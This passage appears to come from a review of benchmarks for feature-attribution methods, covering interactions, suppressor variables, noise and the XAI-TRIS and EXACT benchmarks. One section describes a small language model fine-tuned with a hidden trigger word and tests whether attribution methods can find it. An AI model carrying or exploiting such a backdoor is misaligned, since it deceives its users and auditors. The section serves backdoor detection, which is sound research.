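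An ignored feature is in the data but never affects the output, so its score should be 0. A method that fails here could lead an auditor to accuse a lender of using nationality when the lender's model merely receives it. Lee and colleagues build the case with a classifier that ends in a softmax. Some features add the same amount b to the raw score that each class has before this step, and

softmax(z + b) = softmax(z)

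so the probabilities stay the same. All the methods passed except DeepLIFT, whose error of 62.915 came from a software library, not from the method as its inventors described it. The expected answer of 0 applies only to the probabilities. The same features do change each raw score, so an auditor who explains the raw score of one class should see them get credit.

### Interactions

In the interaction scenario, the weight of a numerical feature x depends on a categorical feature c. The function is y = w⁽¹⁾x if c is 0 and y = w⁽²⁾x if c is 1. Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit score in which salary counts differently for old and young clients.

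Suppose each unit of salary is worth 1 point for a young client (c = 0) and 3 points for an old one (c = 1), and an old client has 2 units. The score is 6, and it would be 2 if the client were young. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the attribution for salary is the change when salary goes to zero, 6 − 0 = 6. The attribution for age is the change when age goes to zero after salary is already gone, 0 − 0 = 0. The Shapley values average over both orders instead:

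salary: ½ · (2 − 0) + ½ · (6 − 0) = 4

age: ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (6 − 2) = 2

On this scenario, the gradient-based methods had an error of 0.000 and Shapley sampling had an error of 0.073. An auditor looking for age discrimination should be wary of that ranking, because the answer scored as perfect gives age no credit, even though age is worth 4 points to this client in the model. I would not count Shapley sampling's error here as a failure.

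### AND, OR and the need for a convention

AND returns 1 only if all its inputs are 1. For example, a model might refuse a loan only when an applicant has both a low income and a short credit history. With two inputs, AND is the product x₁ · x₂ from the first section, where occlusion gave each factor full credit and the Shapley values gave each factor half.

OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1. Suppose an insurer's model flags a claim as suspicious if the claimant lives in a certain district (a = 1) or was born abroad (b = 1), and a claimant meets both conditions. The possible outputs are

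OR(0, 0) = 0, OR(1, 0) = 1, OR(0, 1) = 1, OR(1, 1) = 1

Removing the district leaves OR(0, 1) = 1, and removing the birthplace leaves OR(1, 0) = 1, so the flag stays in both cases. Occlusion therefore gives both features 0, although nothing else in the model could have caused the flag. An auditor who relied on occlusion would conclude that neither feature contributed to it.

For the Shapley values, start from (0, 0) and add the features in each order. If the district comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the birthplace then adds nothing. If the birthplace comes first, the district adds nothing. Hence

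φ(district) = ½ · [OR(1, 0) − OR(0, 0)] + ½ · [OR(1, 1) − OR(0, 1)] = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

and the birthplace gets ½ as well. A third convention removes the features in a fixed order and records each change, which gives 0 to the feature removed first and 1 to the one removed last.

All of these scores are calculated correctly. The zeros are right if the auditor wants to know whether deleting one feature would have saved this claimant from the flag, and the halves are right if the auditor wants to divide responsibility for the flag. A tester has to choose between these questions before calling either answer an error. The equal split can also hide features from an auditor, because each of k active inputs gets only 1/k. If ten features could each trigger the flag alone and all ten are present, each scores 0.1, and an auditor who looks only at scores above 0.2 misses all ten.

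Lee and colleagues chose the equal split. They write true as +1 and false as −1 for both inputs and output. Their reference gives every input the opposite value to the output, and they divide the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from that reference. If an OR has two true inputs, the output changes by 2 and each of those inputs gets 1, half the change. Zero is not a valid input for these networks, so the software supplies a reference with every sample, as XAI-Units' *datagenerator* documentation shows.

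This answer key equals the exact Shapley values, so a method that computed them exactly would have no error. Shapley sampling had an error of 0.010, which is about what chance would produce if Lee and colleagues used 25 random orders, the default in Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* documentation. They took the methods from Captum, an open-source library published by Meta. Gradient times input had a much larger error, 3.287 on OR, because it uses only the slope at the input itself.

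### Features that cancel

A cancelling feature switches off the effect of another one. For a number x with weight w and a switch c that is 0 or 1, the function is

y = w · x · (1 − c)

Lee and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. If a method gives both the temperature and the drug an attribution of 0, a doctor or auditor cannot see that the drug cancelled the temperature's effect on the prediction.

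If w · x = 3 and the switch is on, the output is 0. The answer key removes the switch first and then the number, so it gives the switch −3 and the number +3. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input give both features 0 on the hand-built network, because the switch forces a neuron to zero and its gradient vanishes. With the default settings in XAI-Units' *datagenerator.conflicting* documentation, where each switch is on half the time, giving zeros to every cancelled pair should produce an average error of about 0.167. The three methods' error was 0.175, so this mistake accounts for nearly all of it.

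The Shapley values in the example are +1.5 and −1.5, because the number raises the output only when it comes before the switch. Each is 1.5 away from the answer key, while a score of 0 is 3 away, so the squared Shapley error is a quarter as large. That would reduce 0.175 to about 0.044. Shapley sampling got 0.055, the lowest error of any method, and most of that error comes from the difference in convention. Shapley sampling would beat the gradient-based methods under either convention.

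KernelSHAP, at 0.470, did far worse than methods that missed the cancellation. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods that fit a linear model struggle because the output is not linear. That can't be the whole explanation, because according to Captum's *KernelShap* documentation, the method in theory obtains the same Shapley values as Shapley sampling, whatever the model.

A more likely cause is the number of times each method runs the model. Captum's default for KernelSHAP is 25 altered copies, which is very few for estimating 20 scores. Shapley sampling's 25 random orders take about 500 runs, since each order adds all 20 features one at a time. If Lee and colleagues used the defaults, the result reflects the small number of copies more than KernelSHAP itself. Rerunning KernelSHAP with 500 copies would settle whether this is the cause and would take little compute.

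### A meaningful zero and a jump in the gradient

Sometimes a value of zero carries information. A heart rate of 0 means the heart has stopped, and zero previous loans may be why a lender turns somebody down. Lee and colleagues model this with a function whose output is multiplied by a number m when a particular feature is 0. They say an attribution method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score.

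Their answer key does not require this, because it replaces the feature with a reference value of zero and takes the change in output, so a feature that is already zero always gets 0. Most methods in the table had an error of 0.000 on the hand-built network, but they would all give no credit to a heart rate of zero, even though it means the heart has stopped. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 5 at a heart rate of 0 and a risk of 1 at any other rate. The heart rate of 0 gets no credit if the reference is 0, but it gets 5 − 1 = 4 if the reference is a normal rate of 70. Both the tester and the auditor therefore need a reference other than zero when a value of zero is meaningful.

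Gradient times input did fail this scenario, with an error of 11.899. When the feature is 1, the method uses the slope at that point, which does not capture how much the output differs from its value at 0.

Lee and colleagues illustrate a jump in the gradient with the function ReLU(x − 100), which is 0 up to x = 100 and then rises with slope 1. At x = 99.9, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At x = 100.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient times input is 100.1. Two loan applicants whose incomes differ by a few euros could get nearly the same score but completely different reasons. Attributions that add up to the change in output from its value at x = 0 would go only from 0 to 0.1.

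Shapley sampling was by far the steadiest method on this test, but a steady method can still be wrong. A method that returned the same numbers for every input would get a perfect score of 0.

### Does the answer key favour ablation?

Lee and colleagues derived most of their answers by ablation, setting inputs to a reference value and recording the change in the output. This might favor methods that do the same thing. They did not run plain feature ablation on the tabular data, but how it would have performed can be worked out from their formulas.

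On the weighted sum and the meaningful zero, the answer key is the ablation score, so ablation would score perfectly even if it didn't answer the auditor's question. In the salary example, it would give age 4 points instead of 0. In the hospital example, it would give the drug the expected −3 but the temperature 0 instead of +3. In an OR with two true inputs, it would give both 0 instead of half the credit. Ablation's agreement with the key therefore depends on which of three conventions Lee and colleagues use in each scenario: removing one feature alone, removing features in a fixed order, or splitting the credit equally.

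Averaging scores over all the scenarios would mix these conventions, and the method with the best average would depend partly on how many scenarios use each one. A tester can avoid this by writing down the audit question first ("would the decision change without this feature?" or "how much of the decision is due to this feature?") and using one convention throughout. If a method's output doesn't match the answer key, the tester can check whether it is correct under another convention before failing the method.

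### From hand-built to trained networks

Most attribution errors were higher on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues expected this because a trained network may not have learned the function that the answer key describes. In the cancelling features scenario, the trained networks' predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160, so part of the attribution error must come from the network. In the meaningful zero scenario, the prediction error averaged 1.100 and varied widely from run to run.

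A small prediction error doesn't guarantee that a network has learned AND. The trained networks had an error of just 0.001, but a ten-input AND is true in only one of its 1,024 possible cases, so a network that always answered "false" would have an average error of only about 0.004. Every entry in the AND key depends on that one true case, because the key compares each "false" case with it. If some of the five networks never learned it, Integrated Gradients could go from 0.000 to 0.044 without any fault in the method.

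The ranking of the methods also changed. On cancelling features, Integrated Gradients improved from 0.175 on hand-built networks to 0.060 on trained ones, slightly overtaking Shapley sampling, which went from 0.055 to 0.068. KernelSHAP was the worst on both. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. An auditor who rejected Integrated Gradients because of its hand-built result might have rejected a method that works about as well as Shapley sampling on trained networks.

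For the image tests, Lee and colleagues placed shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained two kinds of network to name the object: a convolutional network with a million parameters, and a vision transformer (which compares patches from anywhere in the image) with about two million. In the balanced data, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the imbalanced data, some objects appeared more often on particular backgrounds, so the background was a clue to the object. The score is the share of attribution that falls on the object and a narrow strip around it.

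| Network and data | Share of attribution on the object | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, balanced | 0.94–0.96 | 86% |
| Convolutional, imbalanced | 0.50–0.53 | 93% |
| Transformer, balanced | 0.68–0.71 | 82% |
| Transformer, imbalanced | 0.49–0.58 | 96% |

The ranges cover DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. All three correctly shifted attribution towards the background when it became useful, but nobody knows how large the shift should have been. The transformer's share of 0.7 on balanced data is even harder to judge. Lee and colleagues think the transformer may lack a convolutional network's built-in preference for nearby pixels. If that led it to use some of the background, 0.7 could be correct.

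### One trigger word, two language models

For the text test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed one-character answer whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle" and to answer normally otherwise. They trained a second version more aggressively. Both versions responded to the trigger in every test, but the second lost much of its general ability. It solved 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 50% for the first version and the original model.

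They then scored each method on the trigger's approximate share of all positive attribution, where 1 is perfect. They used 1,000 prompts per method, except for Shapley sampling, which was so slow that they used 100.

| Method | First version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
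| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Feature ablation is the same procedure in both columns, so the gap between 0.078 and 1.000 must start with a difference between the models. The gap does not show whether ablation failed on the first model. That model may use many words of the prompt, for instance because they affect its confidence in the one-character answer. If so, ablation's attributions would be partly faithful despite the low score, and the answer key, which puts all the credit on one word, would be wrong. Alternatively, the trigger alone may control the answer, and ablation missed it.

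Ablation could miss the trigger because of the OR problem. Language models split rare words into several pieces, and if any one piece is enough to set off the response, removing a single piece changes nothing. This explanation is less likely because Shapley sampling, which divides credit among the pieces in an OR, did no better on the first version. A tester could check by blanking out the trigger, then restoring it and blanking out the other high-scoring words together. If the response disappears only when the trigger is blanked out, the methods have failed, but if it disappears both times, the answer key is incomplete.

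The second column compares different methods on the same model. Integrated Gradients scored 0.040 even though removing one word is enough to change this model's output, so the method fails here, at least with white space as the reference. Lee and colleagues note that its straight path from reference to input passes through points between words that don't correspond to any text.

Someone who hides a trigger in a model would want the model to remain useful, so the first version resembles a real threat more closely than one that can no longer do school mathematics. The 1.000 should not reassure an auditor much. The test also suits ablation, because removing a single word stops the response. If the prompt contained two trigger words, either of which could cause the response alone, removing one at a time would find neither.

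### Testing the software as well as the method

DeepLIFT's error of 62.915 on ignored features shows that an auditor can choose a sound method and still get wrong scores from the software that calculates them. DeepLIFT's inventors suggest explaining a classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities, then subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. A feature that adds the same amount to every class then gets exactly 0. Captum, the software used here, wrongly subtracted the average when a user explained probabilities and failed to subtract it when a user explained raw scores. When Lee and colleagues switched to raw scores, the error fell to 0.991, and when they also subtracted the average, it fell to 0.000.

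Captum's current code no longer subtracts the average from contributions to probabilities, but an ignored feature can still get a nonzero score. Suppose the raw score of class A is x₁ + x₂ and that of class B is x₂, so that only x₁ affects the probabilities. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises class A's raw score from 0 to 2 and its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. For a softmax layer, the current code divides the change in probability by the change in raw score, 0.23 / 2, and multiplies each feature's contribution to the raw score by the result. Since x₁ and x₂ each add 1 to the raw score, each gets about 0.12, even though x₂ does not affect the probabilities. An auditor should run the ignored-feature test on the exact version and output they intend to use.

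A common software check is to add up the scores and compare the total with the change in output. This can catch errors in DeepLIFT, which needs special treatment for every non-linear layer. Most software finds those layers in a built-in list, so if a developer writes a new kind that is not on the list, the software treats it as linear and returns wrong scores. In an example from *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the DNA sequence analysis library tangermeme, the totals were off by between 0.66 and 1.40. Registering the missing layer reduced the discrepancy to about one ten-millionth, which is rounding error.

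The check can also flag correct scores. In another example from the tutorial, Captum and tangermeme gave identical, correct scores, but Captum reported discrepancies of 2.3 to 3.8 because it applied a correction for DNA, which the user had added, before adding up the scores. The check can miss errors too. In the softmax example above, the scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to the right total of 0.23, even though half of that total is assigned to an ignored feature.

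### Scrambling the weights

An older test doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the attribution maps from before and after. They randomized the whole network at once, then cumulatively layer by layer, and then one layer at a time with the rest intact. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. By contrast, the gradient of a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. A companion test compares the trained network's map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

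According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM among the methods that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Judging maps by eye, as the field largely had, can miss this failure because such a method acts rather like an edge detector, which draws a convincing outline of a dog without using any model.

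People can disagree about how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity. For some methods, maps that looked almost the same to a person differed clearly on at least one measure.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised a more serious objection, that the choice of task can confound the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, and a method that multiplies by the input gives the black background 0 whatever the weights are. The maps of a trained network and one with scrambled weights can therefore look alike even if the method works. To avoid this, the paper put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed from those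 of a network with random weights. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so the paper found no reason in this kind of test to prefer either.

The paper still agrees with Adebayo and colleagues that nobody should debug a model with a method that doesn't depend on that model. Its result for guided backpropagation covers only the tasks it tested. That result is compatible with the method's poor performance on Yang and Kim's pasted dogs, because a method can identify which of two objects a network uses and still be poor at showing how much the network uses it.

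Passing the test proves little. A program that printed new random numbers every time would pass, since its maps would never resemble each other. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles the layers of its own image classifier, finds low similarity between the maps, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Checking whether they highlight the right regions requires a case with a known answer.

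## What happens when the data contain noise and correlated features?

In most of the cases so far, the inputs determined the right output exactly, but real data are messier. Hospital records, for example, contain measurements unrelated to the disease, some of the diagnoses are wrong, and even the useful measurements are imprecise. Noise changes what a model learns, so an attribution that looks wrong may accurately describe a model that learned an unexpected pattern. A tester who adds several kinds of noise at once will struggle to tell whether a wrong-looking attribution comes from the model or the method.

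### Four kinds of noise

Irrelevant features are unrelated to the target and to the useful features, but a model trained on limited data still gives them small weights by chance. Suppose the target is x₁ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and a dataset of 400 examples also contains 100 irrelevant features on the same scale as x₁. Linear regression will give x₁ a weight near 1 and each irrelevant feature a weight of around 0.05, some positive and some negative. Ignoring signs, the 100 small weights add up to between 4 and 5, so the noise mass of the gradient is about 80%. The gradient is still a correct attribution, because the model does have those weights. A test that checks only the top feature would not detect this noise mass, since x₁ still ranks first by a wide margin.

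Label noise means that some training labels are wrong. If a random 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a model that learns the resulting probabilities never predicts one above 0.9 or below 0.1. Attributions of that probability shrink by a fifth, even though each feature is still related to the true labels in the same way. A large model may also memorise the wrong labels, using whatever details set those examples apart.

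A weak signal is a useful feature that is faint compared with the noise around it. If it is too faint, the model doesn't learn to use it, so even a perfect attribution method cannot show the model using it.

Shared noise affects both a useful feature and another feature that is useless on its own. The model can estimate the noise from the second feature and subtract it from the first. More training data usually reduces a model's reliance on irrelevant features, but it does not stop the model from using shared noise, because doing so improves its predictions.

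### A hundred irrelevant features

*ChaosMining* (2024) is a benchmark that changes one condition at a time. Its numerical part uses 15 formulas, each with one to ten useful features. The standard setup adds 100 irrelevant features and a little label noise, and trains a small network on 8,000 of 10,000 examples. For a formula with k useful features, the score is the fraction of those features that a method ranks in its top k.

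The four methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation) gave better attributions when the network made better predictions. Both improved with fewer irrelevant features, cleaner labels and more data. A low attribution score in a noisy test may therefore be due to the network rather than the attribution method, so testers should report the network's accuracy on new data next to every attribution score.

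The plain gradient was consistently best at finding the useful features. But when *ChaosMining* compared the sizes of the scores with exact values calculated from the formulas, Integrated Gradients came first, ablation second and the gradient last.

Part of the reason is probably that the features are centred on zero and the reference input is also zero. Suppose a network gives a useful feature a weight of 1 and an irrelevant one a weight of 0.05. For an input where the useful feature is 0.01 and the irrelevant one is 0.6, their contributions are 0.01 and 0.03. Integrated Gradients correctly ranks the irrelevant feature higher for this input but loses a point for doing so. An auditor who wants to know which features a model relies on in general should average the size of the scores over many inputs before ranking them.

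For its image tests, *ChaosMining* placed photographs of objects such as cats and ships on backgrounds of random static or flower photographs, with the object filling only 2% of the picture. Both the networks and the attribution methods performed better with flowers than with static, although flowers look more distracting to a person. They also performed better when the object was always in the centre. A test with only static backgrounds could therefore make a method look worse than it would on photographs, and a test with only centred objects could make it look better than it would if the objects' positions varied.

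The audio part of *ChaosMining* had ten channels, with a spoken command in one and noise in the other nine. When the command could be in any channel, none of the networks learned the task. *ChaosMining* dropped those cases because there was nothing for an attribution method to explain.

The irrelevant features in the numerical part are independent of the useful ones, so no network can use them to cancel noise. Testing for noise cancellation requires a different design.

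### A feature that only cancels noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start with two features:

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n

Here z is what the model should predict and n is noise that has nothing to do with z. Subtracting one feature from the other gives

x₁ − x₂ = (z + n) − n = z

so the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ is always right. It has to use x₂, even though x₂ alone says nothing about z. A feature like x₂ is a suppressor variable.

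*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. Let z be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, let n be 1 for men and −1 for women, and let the marker's reading be z + n, with equal numbers of patients in all four groups. The marker alone gives the right diagnosis for 75% of patients, because half of them have a reading of 0, which could mean an ill woman or a healthy man, and guessing is right for half of those. Sex alone is right for 50%, the same as guessing, but the marker and sex together are right for every patient.

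The table shows each patient's scores for marker and sex, in that order. The reference input sets both features to 0, their average.

| Patient | Marker | Sex | Output | Integrated Gradients, interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −½, −½ |
| Ill woman | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Healthy woman | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

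The model calls half of the women and half of the men ill, and it is right every time. Yet Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP attribute the ill woman's diagnosis entirely to her sex and not at all to her blood test. They also give sex a score of +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model is biased towards calling women ill. Observational SHAP takes correlations into account but still gives sex half the credit for two of the four patients.

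Usually the two features share only part of their noise. If c is the correlation between the noise in x₁ and x₂, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues use a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which give the suppressor a slightly larger weight than the informative feature. With other values, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large, so an auditor cannot exclude suppressors by looking only at the top scores.

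Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for many other methods and find that LIME, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations also give the suppressor credit. Permutation importance shuffles one feature among the patients and measures how much the error grows. In the medical example, shuffling the marker raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and shuffling sex raises it from 0 to 2. The paper's printed formula for Integrated Gradients mistakenly contains squares of the feature values. For a linear model, the score should be the weight times the distance from the reference, but correcting this does not change the conclusion.

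Perturbation metrics have the same property. Replacing sex with 0 makes the predictions worse, so a deletion test that tracks prediction error gives a higher score to a method that highlights sex. A tester who thinks suppressors should get no credit cannot treat such a test as neutral.

A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use the correlations in the training data. The simplest, called Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example the output equals z, so the marker gets Cov(z + n, z) = 1 and sex gets Cov(n, z) = 0. But Pattern can also give nonzero scores to features the model doesn't use. If the records contained a second copy of the marker reading and the model didn't use it, the copy would also score 1.

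### Is the suppressor's score a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues call a significant score for a feature that has no association with the target a false positive. When people hear that a feature is important for predicting a disease, they assume that it is related to the disease. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may treat it as a risk factor, and a researcher may spend years looking for a biological link that does not exist. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature a significant score only if that feature is associated with the target.

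They also question what it means to "use" a feature. In the medical example, changing n itself would change both the recorded sex and the marker's normal level. The two changes would cancel, so the output would stay the same. The output changes only if somebody edits the recorded sex without changing the blood test result, which creates a patient who could not exist.

The opposing view is that an attribution should be what Chen and colleagues call "true to the model", and this model contains the term −x₂. An auditor who sees a score of zero for sex might tell the hospital that it can safely delete the column, but deleting it would lower accuracy from 100% to 75%.

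The model could also fail at another hospital. Suppose a new laboratory already corrects the marker for sex before reporting it, so that x₁ = z. The model then subtracts the sex difference a second time and computes z − n. Ill men and healthy women, half of all patients, get an output of 0, which gives no diagnosis. Audits exist to find this kind of hidden dependence, but Pattern scores from the first hospital would not reveal it.

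Taking the data as the standard doesn't automatically give the suppressor a score of zero either. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a feature's marginal importance as how much it improves the best possible predictions on its own, and its conditional importance as how much it improves them when all the other features are already available. With mean squared error, sex has a marginal importance of 0 in the medical example but a conditional importance of ½, because a doctor who has seen the blood test can predict the disease better by also knowing the patient's sex. The Shapley version averages the two and gives ¼.

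Which reading an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Audit question | Answer in the example | What the score has to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Would the output change if only the recorded sex changed? | Yes, by 2 | Use by the model |
| Could the model fail where the marker's normal level is different? | Yes | Use by the model |
| Does the model need sex to be accurate? | Yes, 100% against 75% | Conditional importance |
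| Do men and women get different outputs overall? | No | Association with the output |
| Is sex a risk factor for the disease? | No | Association with the target |

The first three questions are about what the model does with the feature, and a score of zero would be the wrong answer to all of them. For the last two, a nonzero score can fairly be called a "false positive". An auditor can also answer the fourth question without an attribution method, by comparing the outputs for men and women. That comparison is easy and would prevent the false accusation of bias in this example.

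The opposite mistake is also possible. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that a model that doesn't take race as an input may still receive features associated with it, such as where a person lives. An attribution for that model can make it seem that there is no racial bias, even if the underlying data are highly biased.

### An image with a known distractor

The linear study by Wilming and colleagues, first published in 2021, extends the two-feature case to images of 8 × 8 pixels. An image's class affects blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varies at random and independently of the class, affects the upper left and upper right corners. A good classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left. The answer key includes only pixels associated with the class, so any attribution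 on the right half of the image counts as an error.

The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, then trained linear classifiers on them. They measured how often each attribution method ranked a relevant pixel above an irrelevant one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With no signal, the classifiers got about 60% of their training images right but only 50% of new ones, so they had learned only chance patterns in the training data, and every attribution method scored at chance. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect. Pattern and three related methods scored close to 1, SHAP and LRP were in between, and LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. Permutation importance and LRP assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

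A method could reproduce the model perfectly and still fail this test, so LIME's result of 0.6 does not show that LIME is unfaithful. The classifier is linear, so a map of its weights describes it completely, and that map also highlights the upper right corner, where the classifier has substantial weights.

The winning methods also have a weakness. For single images, the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution (versions of Pattern for neural networks) closely matched their average map for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image being explained. An auditor using them to explain a patient's diagnosis would get nearly the same map for every patient.

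### Tetris pieces on three backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to problems that mostly require non-linear models. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped pieces like those in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the piece changes the background by multiplication instead of addition.
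- In the rigid task, the piece can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both pieces are always present, each either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The class depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which nearby pixels are correlated, and photographs. This makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images. In the smoothed version, a pixel next to the piece shares noise with the pixels under it, so it can act as a suppressor.

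Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of network per task, along with four controls that don't use the network: two edge detectors, random scores and the image itself. One of their measures is the share of attribution on relevant pixels, which is 1 minus the noise mass. Another, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the attribution would have to move to cover the relevant pixels.

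Correlated noise lowered the scores in most cases. The Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid and XOR tasks when the background was smoothed. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but worse on the rigid task, where there is no fixed pattern to learn.

The backgrounds are hard to compare directly because the strength of the signal often differs between them. Clark and colleagues adjusted it until the networks reached at least 80% accuracy. On the rigid task, where the drop was clearest, the piece had a weight of 0.575 in the mix with independent noise but only 0.375 with smoothed noise. The lower scores could come from the correlated noise, the weaker signal or both. XOR is a fairer comparison because the weight was 0.1 in both versions and the networks were at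 least 99.9% accurate.

Smoothing can explain the edge detector's success. It removes sharp edges from the background and leaves the piece as the only sharp object in the picture, so any method that draws outlines will find it. An attribution method that loses to an edge detector may still be useful, but the result gives an auditor no reason to trust it on that task. Adding a second sharp piece unrelated to the class would make the edge detector a much weaker control, because it would highlight both pieces.

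Networks of different designs also produced very different attribution maps while solving the same task. Clark and colleagues see this as a risk to users' trust, though given the Rashomon effect the maps may all be correct. They acknowledge that a network may need only some of the relevant pixels, so they prefer measures that penalize attribution to irrelevant pixels more than missing attribution to relevant ones.

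### A shared leaderboard

Researchers usually choose which methods to test and create their own test data, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website where a developer can upload the code of an attribution method. The site automatically scores the method on benchmark datasets with known answers and places it on a leaderboard. All methods tested on a dataset are scored on the same images with the same measures, so their results can be compared. At the time of the paper, the prototype had run only on XAI-TRIS. The team planned to add the linear distractor images and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions.

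The brain scans make the test more realistic. They come from 1,007 healthy adults, and each image has three to five artificial bright spots, either all round or all irregular. The network has to classify the images by the shape of the spots. The tester knows where the spots are, while the surrounding brain tissue is real and can act as a suppressor.

All three datasets count a feature as relevant only if it is related to the target. A leaderboard built on them would rank methods by how well they answer the last question in the table of audit questions, and could place a method near the bottom even if it correctly identifies the features the model uses. EXACT would serve auditors better if it also had hand-built models and a second ranking based on how well methods identify the features a model uses.

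### Taking the credit away from suppressors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to individual predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does, which gives a weight for each feature. It then applies those weights to real training examples, counting those close to the input more heavily. Finally, it scores each feature by its covariance with the result, divided by the result's variance plus a small constant for stability.

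Their worked example has two useful signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so a model can classify perfectly by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁ · s₂. The gradient of this product is s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. For an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient scores are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃ scores as high as x₁. PatternLocal's scores for this input are proportional to 1, 2 and 0.

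The suppressor's zero attribution depends on how wide a neighbourhood the method uses. Gjølbye and colleagues present the result for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated and vary by about the same amount. The covariances then become proportional to the original weights, and the suppressor is again given a nonzero attribution. A very wide neighbourhood avoids this but makes the explanation less specific to the input.

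On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except that edge detectors did as well or better on the rigid task with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison that the original benchmark lacked, holding the signal in the XOR task constant while gradually replacing independent noise with correlated noise. PatternLocal stayed about the same and every other method got worse, which is better evidence that correlated noise itself causes the drop.

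The results on the brain scans were less favourable. The table shows the earth mover's distance and the noise mass, first for the complete maps and then for only the regions scoring above 0.9 out of 1. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Distance, complete map | Noise mass, complete map | Distance, top regions | Noise mass, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
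| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

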